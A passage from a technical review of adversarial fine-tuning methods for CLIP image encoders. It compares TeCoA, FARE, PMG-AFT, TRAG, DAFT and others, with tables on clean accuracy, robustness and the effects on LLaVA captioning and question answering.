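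Their best clean results came from soups of four ViT-B/16s: the original robust network, versions fine-tuned for ℓ2 and ℓ1 attacks, and one fine-tuned on clean images for 100 epochs. The table compares one soup with other models, both on ImageNet alone and on average across ImageNet and seven variants, such as sketches and corrupted photographs.

| Model | Networks run per image | ImageNet | Mean of eight test sets |
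|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 1 | 82.64% | 55.84% |
| Adversarial training | 1 | 76.88% | 56.09% |
| Soup of four | 1 | 82.49% | 59.46% |
| Averaged outputs of the same four | 4 | 81.31% | 60.02% |
| AdvProp | 1 | 83.39% | 60.14% |

The soup recovers nearly all of the 5.8 points of ImageNet accuracy that adversarial training lost. It is also more accurate on images with natural changes than models from either standard or adversarial training, though slightly less accurate than AdvProp. But Croce and colleagues chose its weights to maximise accuracy on unattacked images, using 1,000 labelled images from each test set, and they don't report its accuracy under attack. The 82.49% therefore doesn't show that the soup is both accurate on clean images and robust to attack.

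## Can a pretrained model be made robust without losing its clean performance?

Brief adversarial fine-tuning can make a pretrained model much more robust, but no method so far preserves all of its clean performance. The loss is easy to miss because most of it can occur on datasets that weren't used in fine-tuning. CLIP, the model used in most of this research, can become more accurate on ImageNet while losing 38 percentage points of accuracy on difficult photographs of the same kinds of object. Even with the strongest method in a recent comparison, CLIP loses an average of seven points on other datasets at a perturbation budget of 2/255.

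### Zero-shot classification and narrow fine-tuning

CLIP's image encoder φ and text encoder ψ turn images and captions into lists of numbers called embeddings. Its zero-shot classifier picks the class k whose caption $t_k$ has the highest cosine similarity to the image:

$$s_k(x)=\cos\big(\varphi(x),\psi(t_k)\big).$$

A user can switch from classifying pets to classifying car models just by writing new captions. But fine-tuning the image encoder on one set of classes also changes the similarities for every other set.

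Fine-tuning a pretrained model can lower its accuracy on other datasets even when the training images are unaltered. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B/32 on 100,000 such images from ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy rose from 59.75% to 67.19%, but mean accuracy on 14 other datasets fell from 62.03% to 60.46%, with losses of more than five points on datasets of car models and food dishes. Fine-tuning on 100,000 captioned web images, which resemble CLIP's pretraining data, left the mean almost unchanged at 62.14%.

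### TeCoA and FARE

TeCoA, which Mao and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies ordinary adversarial training to the zero-shot classifier. It keeps the text encoder fixed and trains the image encoder to match each attacked image to the caption of its correct class:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{s_y(x+\delta)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{s_k(x+\delta)/\tau}}.$$

Here y is the correct class, and τ is a constant that controls how sharply the probabilities respond to the similarities.

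In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) point out two weaknesses of this loss. It uses only the captions of ImageNet's classes, so training can distort an image's similarity to any other text. It also ignores the length of the embedding, because cosine similarity depends only on direction. Larger systems such as LLaVA use the length, so changing it can harm them even if CLIP's classifications stay the same.

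Their alternative, FARE, uses neither labels nor captions. It trains the image encoder so that the embedding of an attacked image stays close to the original CLIP's embedding of the clean image:

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\lVert\varphi(x+\delta)-\varphi_{\text{orig}}(x)\big\rVert_2^2.$$

Because δ may be zero, a small loss also keeps the clean embedding near its original value. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an embedding moves by d, its similarity to any text changes by at most 2d divided by the original embedding's length. For example, if the length is 10 and d is 0.5, the similarity changes by at most 0.1.

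In practice, the embeddings move much further. Cui, Guan and Zhang (2026), in *Textual Response-Aware Guidance for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness of Vision-Language Models*, measured how far the embeddings of clean images from 15 datasets moved after fine-tuning at 2/255. Their averages correspond to a rotation of about 23 degrees with FARE and 39 degrees with TeCoA. FARE therefore preserves the original embeddings better than TeCoA, but far from perfectly.

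### Where the lost accuracy appears

*Double Visual Defense*, by Wang and colleagues, compares OpenAI's CLIP-L/14 with versions fine-tuned on ImageNet by each method. All figures in the table are percentages for clean images, and the last four rows are retrieval tests.

| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.5 | 80.1 | 74.5 | 74.9 | 70.8 |
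| ImageNet-V2 | 69.8 | 70.5 | 67.3 | 64.1 | 62.2 |
| ImageNet-A | 70.8 | 32.5 | 40.6 | 19.8 | 23.7 |
| ImageNet-R | 87.8 | 80.1 | 85.5 | 74.4 | 80.2 |
| ObjectNet | 68.9 | 47.6 | 53.4 | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 59.6 | 58.4 | 59.7 | 54.2 | 56.7 |
| COCO, finding images | 36.5 | 32.9 | 38.6 | 27.8 | 34.2 |
| COCO, finding captions | 56.4 | 40.3 | 53.6 | 32.9 | 45.9 |
| Flickr30k, finding images | 65.3 | 60.3 | 68.5 | 53.0 | 54.0 |
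| Flickr30k, finding captions | 85.1 | 69.8 | 84.1 | 58.5 | 77.6 |

TeCoA at 4/255 lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 points on ImageNet but by 51 points on the difficult photographs of ImageNet-A. FARE loses less accuracy on ImageNet-A, but still drops 30 points at 2/255 and 47 at 4/255.

Narrow fine-tuning images may be part of the cause of these losses, but the attacks used in training probably contribute too. ΔCLIP, whose adversarial training used web images from the start, also did much worse on ImageNet-A than a standard model with the same architecture. Unfamiliar class names cannot explain the losses, because ImageNet-A's 200 classes all belong to ImageNet.

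The two methods differ most clearly in retrieval. At 2/255, TeCoA lowers CLIP's caption retrieval on COCO by 16 points, whereas FARE lowers it by 2.8 points and improves image retrieval. A caption may describe several objects and how they relate, but TeCoA trains the encoder with single-class labels, which do little to preserve that information.

Schlarmann and colleagues tested the same four kinds of fine-tuning on 13 zero-shot datasets other than ImageNet. They measured robustness with two of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks. The table gives mean accuracy in percent.

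| Model | Clean | Attacks at 2/255 | Attacks at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 60.0 | 43.6 | 27.0 |
| FARE, 2/255 | 67.0 | 43.1 | 20.5 |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 54.2 | 42.3 | 31.9 |
| FARE, 4/255 | 61.1 | 45.9 | 32.4 |

FARE trained at 4/255 is better than TeCoA trained at 2/255 in every column, so its advantage is not just a different balance between clean and robust accuracy. FARE's loss of clean accuracy still varies widely between datasets, which the mean doesn't show. At 2/255, it loses seven points on car models (77.9% to 70.5%) but 37 on the satellite images of EuroSAT (62.6% to 25.4%).

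### Guidance from the original model

PMG-AFT keeps TeCoA's labels but uses the original CLIP as a second teacher. Wang, Zhang and colleagues, in *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, train the image encoder with the loss

$$L_{\text{TeCoA}}+\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p_{\text{orig}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x')\,\|\,p(x)\big),$$

where x′ is the attacked image and p gives the model's class probabilities. The term with α keeps the new model's predictions near those of the original CLIP for the same attacked image. The term with β keeps the new model's predictions for clean and attacked images close together.

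They fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 on Tiny-ImageNet with a budget of 1/255 and tested it on 16 datasets, including Tiny-ImageNet. They also tried keeping the encoder's weights fixed and training only visual prompts, which are small sets of learned values added to the model's input. The table gives mean accuracies in percent.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.98 | 17.38 | 1.74 |
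| Clean images only | 54.76 | 13.79 | – |
| TeCoA | 46.99 | 26.96 | 10.33 |
| PMG-AFT | 55.71 | 31.95 | 17.91 |
| TeCoA, visual prompts only | 28.50 | 18.27 | – |
| PMG-AFT, visual prompts only | 36.03 | 22.74 | – |

In the row for clean images, TeCoA loses 13 points. About five of those are lost to fine-tuning on a small dataset, and the other eight to adding the attacks. PMG-AFT recovers nearly nine points, which puts it slightly above the model fine-tuned on clean images.

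Almost all of that recovery comes from the original CLIP's predictions. With the α term alone, clean accuracy was 58.28% and PGD accuracy was 28.44%. Adding the β term lowered clean accuracy by 2.6 points and raised robustness by 3.6 points, so a user who cares most about clean images could leave it out.

TGA-ZSR, introduced in *Text-Guided Attention is All You Need for Zero-Shot Robustness* (Yu, Zhang and Xu, 2024), tries to preserve CLIP's attention to the relevant parts of an image. It computes an attention map by comparing the features of each part of the image with the embedding of the correct caption. Yu, Zhang and Xu found that attacks often move the attention from an object to the background. Their method therefore adds two penalties to the classification loss. The first keeps the new model's map of an attacked image close to the original CLIP's map of the clean image, and the second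 keeps the two models' maps of the clean image close to each other.

Clean accuracy can still fall on other datasets. When Cui and colleagues applied TGA-ZSR to ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 2/255, clean accuracy rose from 61.89% to 70.53% on ImageNet but fell from 65.9% to 51.4% on average across 15 other datasets.

TGA-ZSR's robustness is also uncertain. Yu and colleagues reported a 9.58-point gain over the previous best method under PGD. In tests at 2/255, *Finetune Like You Pretrain* found that a TGA-ZSR model tuned at 1/255 kept 9.31% accuracy under PGD but only 0.02% under AutoAttack, while TeCoA's accuracy fell from 17.89% to 16.57%. Cui and colleagues' version of TGA-ZSR, tuned at 2/255, kept 29.32% under two of AutoAttack's attacks, so the collapse may depend on the training settings. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) notes that settings chosen for Tiny-ImageNet work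 less well on ImageNet.

### Fine-tuning that imitates pretraining

*Finetune Like You Pretrain* proposes AdvFLYP, which replaces class labels with the kind of data and loss used to pretrain CLIP. It attacks web images and trains the image encoder to match each attacked image to its own caption rather than to the other captions in the batch. The training set is one million image-text pairs from LAION-400M, according to the *AdvFLYP* model card. The full version also penalises changes in the embeddings, which helps clean accuracy, and changes in the similarity scores, which helps robustness.

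The next table gives mean results, in percent, across 14 datasets for a ViT-B/32 at 1/255. Two rows separate the effect of the loss from the effect of the text.

| Fine-tuning | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 62.03 | 0.05 |
| TeCoA | 51.35 | 32.17 |
| ImageNet class names with CLIP's loss | 51.66 | 31.23 |
| PMG-AFT | 54.25 | 33.89 |
| ImageNet with generated captions, CLIP's loss and both penalties | – | 36.93 |
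| Full AdvFLYP | 55.84 | 37.74 |

AdvFLYP beats PMG-AFT on both measures but remains 6.2 points below the original CLIP on clean images. CLIP's loss does not help when the text consists only of class names. Training on ordinary ImageNet images with descriptions from another AI model instead of class names gives most of AdvFLYP's robustness, which suggests that descriptive text matters more than the source of the images. No result is available to show whether this training also preserves clean accuracy.

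Raising the batch size from 256 to 512 or 1,024 improved clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Training the text encoder along with the image encoder lowered both, to 53.81% clean and 33.89% robust accuracy.

AdvFLYP did not keep its advantage when other methods were trained on similar data. Cui and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 with each method on CC3M, a collection of captioned web images, and tested the resulting models on 16 datasets with perturbations of up to 2/255. FARE did better on both measures, with 59.37% clean and 30.14% robust accuracy, compared with 57.00% and 28.98% for AdvFLYP. PMG-AFT was 1.5 points less accurate than AdvFLYP on clean images but 3.5 points more accurate under attack.

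### The cost at each budget

Many papers on CLIP test only against perturbations of 1/255, a quarter of the usual ImageNet budget. Those results are weak evidence of robustness to stronger attacks. For example, the full AdvFLYP model, tuned at 1/255, has 20.35% accuracy under AutoAttack at 2/255 and 3.98% at 4/255.

Cui and colleagues therefore fine-tuned a separate ViT-B/32 on ImageNet for each budget and attacked it with the same budget. Their comparison includes AGFT, which trains on the original model's softened predictions instead of hard labels, and their own method, TRAG. Each cell gives mean clean accuracy on 16 datasets, then accuracy under two of AutoAttack's attacks, in percent. The original CLIP has 65.60% clean accuracy.

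| Method | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TeCoA | 56.31 / 38.43 | 49.20 / 26.33 | 37.45 / 13.95 |
| PMG-AFT | 59.58 / 42.72 | 54.08 / 31.99 | 42.01 / 17.59 |
| TGA-ZSR | 58.37 / 37.66 | 52.57 / 29.32 | 43.86 / 18.71 |
| FARE | 61.90 / 38.66 | 57.09 / 29.34 | 47.74 / 17.88 |
| AGFT | 60.94 / 43.18 | 56.35 / 33.60 | 48.97 / 21.41 |
| TRAG | 63.66 / 44.39 | 59.60 / 35.09 | 54.55 / 22.18 |

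At a perturbation budget of 1/255, the best methods lose two to five points of clean accuracy. At 4/255, TRAG loses 11 points and FARE loses 18. The choice of method also matters more at the larger budget, where the gap between TeCoA and TRAG grows from 7 to 17 points.

TRAG is based on the observation that some changes to an image's embedding affect its classification more than others. If the embeddings of two classes' captions differ only along a horizontal axis, moving the image's embedding vertically changes both scores by the same amount, so the model's choice stays the same. FARE penalises movement in every direction equally, whereas TRAG penalises it most strongly along the directions in which CLIP's text embeddings move when the input words change slightly. TRAG adds this penalty to TeCoA's loss.

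In the ablation, TRAG's directional penalty made only a modest difference. When Cui and colleagues replaced it with one that was equal in all directions and kept the rest of the training the same, the model had 58.69% clean accuracy and 34.44% robust accuracy at 2/255. That is within one percentage point of TRAG on both measures and well ahead of FARE. Most of TRAG's lead over FARE therefore comes from combining labels with feature matching, or from other training settings.

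The 16-dataset mean also understates TRAG's loss of clean accuracy on the other datasets, because it includes ImageNet, where fine-tuning raised accuracy to 71.16%. On those other 15, the original CLIP averages 65.9%, TRAG 58.8% and FARE 57.1%. TRAG loses only 0.2 points on CIFAR-100 but about 21 on both Food-101 and EuroSAT.

R-Adapt, from Nie and colleagues (2026), may further reduce the loss of clean accuracy at a perturbation size of 4/255. They report 10.8 points more clean accuracy than FARE and 4.4 points more robustness under AutoAttack, averaged over 16 datasets, with 640 times fewer training images.

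### Changing fewer weights

Leaving a pretrained model's weights unchanged may not be enough to preserve its clean accuracy. The visual prompts in the PMG-AFT experiment left CLIP's weights untouched, yet clean accuracy fell by 24 to 31 points and robustness improved less than with full fine-tuning. Changing less of the model might still prevent some of the damage if large changes cause it.

Weight interpolation instead fine-tunes the whole encoder and then averages its weights with those of the original CLIP, as in soups of robust and standard classifiers. Wang, Zhang and colleagues compared it with PMG-AFT and found that PMG-AFT had better clean and robust accuracy. They argue that interpolation limits how much the weights change but does not directly optimize for robustness on new datasets.

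In *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025), Li, Noirot Ferrand and colleagues compared seven ways to fine-tune a ViT-Base. In five of them, the number of parameters updated is less than 4% of the model's total. The fine-tuning was not adversarial, so the study measures how much robustness a model happens to have while it learns a new task. The researchers attacked the models with PGD at 1/255 on five datasets and used a sixth, DomainNet, to test robustness to changes of style, such as from photographs to drawings.

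On Caltech-256, a set of images of everyday objects, several of the methods reached about 90% clean accuracy within 1,000 training steps. Robust accuracy peaked at about 25% near step 400 and then fell to about 10%. Stopping early would preserve some robustness, but only against tiny changes to the images.

To compare methods, Li and colleagues plotted the best combinations of clean and robust accuracy reached during training and measured the area under each curve. BitFit, which updates only the bias terms, did best on CIFAR-10, with an area of 0.21 compared with 0.11 for full fine-tuning. Compacter, which inserts small trainable modules, did best on the three harder datasets. On Caltech-256, it scored 0.34 compared with 0.26 for full fine-tuning. The paper reports a 57.5% lead over the average for Compacter on that dataset, but its table implies 24%. Training only the final layer did poorly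 throughout, so updating fewer parameters is not always better. On DomainNet, accuracy on unfamiliar styles rose with ordinary accuracy, with no comparable trade-off.

Another approach, for ordinary classifiers, is to start from a network that is already robust. TWINS (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) adversarially fine-tunes such a network on a new dataset. It trains two versions together, one of which keeps the batch-normalisation means and variances from pretraining. This is meant to preserve robustness while improving accuracy on the new task. The technique can't be applied directly to CLIP's vision transformers because they have no batch normalisation.

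### Captions and questions about images

A developer can replace LLaVA's CLIP encoder with a robust one and leave the rest of the system unchanged. Schlarmann and colleagues tried 150 attacks at 4/255 to make LLaVA output a chosen sentence, such as advice to sell stocks. All of them succeeded with the original encoder, and none succeeded with the TeCoA or FARE encoders tuned at 4/255.

The next table gives their results on clean images for LLaVA-1.5 7B. Captioning scores use CIDEr, which measures agreement with human captions and can exceed 100.

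| Test | Original CLIP | TeCoA, 2/255 | FARE, 2/255 | TeCoA, 4/255 | FARE, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO captions | 115.5 | 98.4 | 109.9 | 88.3 | 102.4 |
| Flickr30k captions | 77.5 | 57.1 | 71.1 | 48.6 | 61.6 |
| VQAv2 (general questions) | 74.5 | 66.9 | 71.7 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| TextVQA (reading text) | 37.1 | 24.1 | 31.9 | 20.7 | 27.6 |
| POPE (whether an object is present) | 84.5 | 75.9 | 80.8 | 72.2 | 76.3 |
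| ScienceQA | 64.5 | 61.1 | 63.4 | 59.9 | 62.3 |

FARE loses less than TeCoA on every test, as its design would suggest, since it keeps embeddings close to the originals that the language model was trained on. At 4/255, FARE lowers LLaVA's score by 8% on general questions but by 26% on reading text, perhaps because recognizing letters depends on fine details that a robust encoder learns to discard. The ScienceQA score changes little.

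TRAG's advantage over FARE in classification mostly disappears in captioning and visual question answering. With encoders tuned at 2/255, Cui and colleagues measured a clean COCO score of 116.2 for TRAG and 115.7 for FARE. TRAG was 1.4 points better on VQAv2 but 1.5 worse on Flickr30k captions.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked on PMG-AFT, added captions to FARE's approach in *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model*. Their method, DAFT, keeps the embeddings of attacked images close to the original embeddings. It also trains the model to match each attacked image to its own caption better than to the most similar wrong caption in the batch. They fine-tuned every method on COCO at 4/255. The table gives averages over 11 classification datasets, two captioning datasets and four question-answering datasets.

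| Encoder | Classification, clean | Captions, clean | Questions, clean | Questions, attacks at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.4% | 102.4 | 55.3% | 0.4% |
| TeCoA | 40.4% | 64.7 | 43.0% | 21.3% |
| PMG-AFT | 40.1% | 66.1 | 42.5% | 20.9% |
| FARE | 58.3% | 82.7 | 48.1% | 23.6% |
| DAFT | 57.4% | 80.8 | 47.5% | 24.5% |

DAFT is more robust than FARE but slightly worse on clean images in all three kinds of task, so captions did not reduce the loss of clean performance here. One exception to this loss is VizWiz, the set of questions from blind people, where all four robust encoders scored about 42.5% and the original CLIP scored 38.8%.

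These results also show how heavily TeCoA depends on its labels. COCO has only 80 object categories, while ImageNet has 1,000 classes. Schlarmann and colleagues' TeCoA model, tuned on ImageNet at 4/255, averages 54.6% on the same 11 classification datasets, 14 points higher than the version tuned on COCO. For FARE, which uses no labels, the difference is only four points. COCO is also a smaller dataset, but that affects both methods.

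Retraining the language side to suit the new encoder might recover more clean performance, since none of these tests retrained it. ΔLLaVA, whose language side was trained with the ΔCLIP encoder, lost only 1.1 points on average. But adding attacks to that training stage cannot replace a robust encoder. *Double Visual Defense* reports that training collapsed when this was tried on a LLaVA with the ordinary CLIP encoder.
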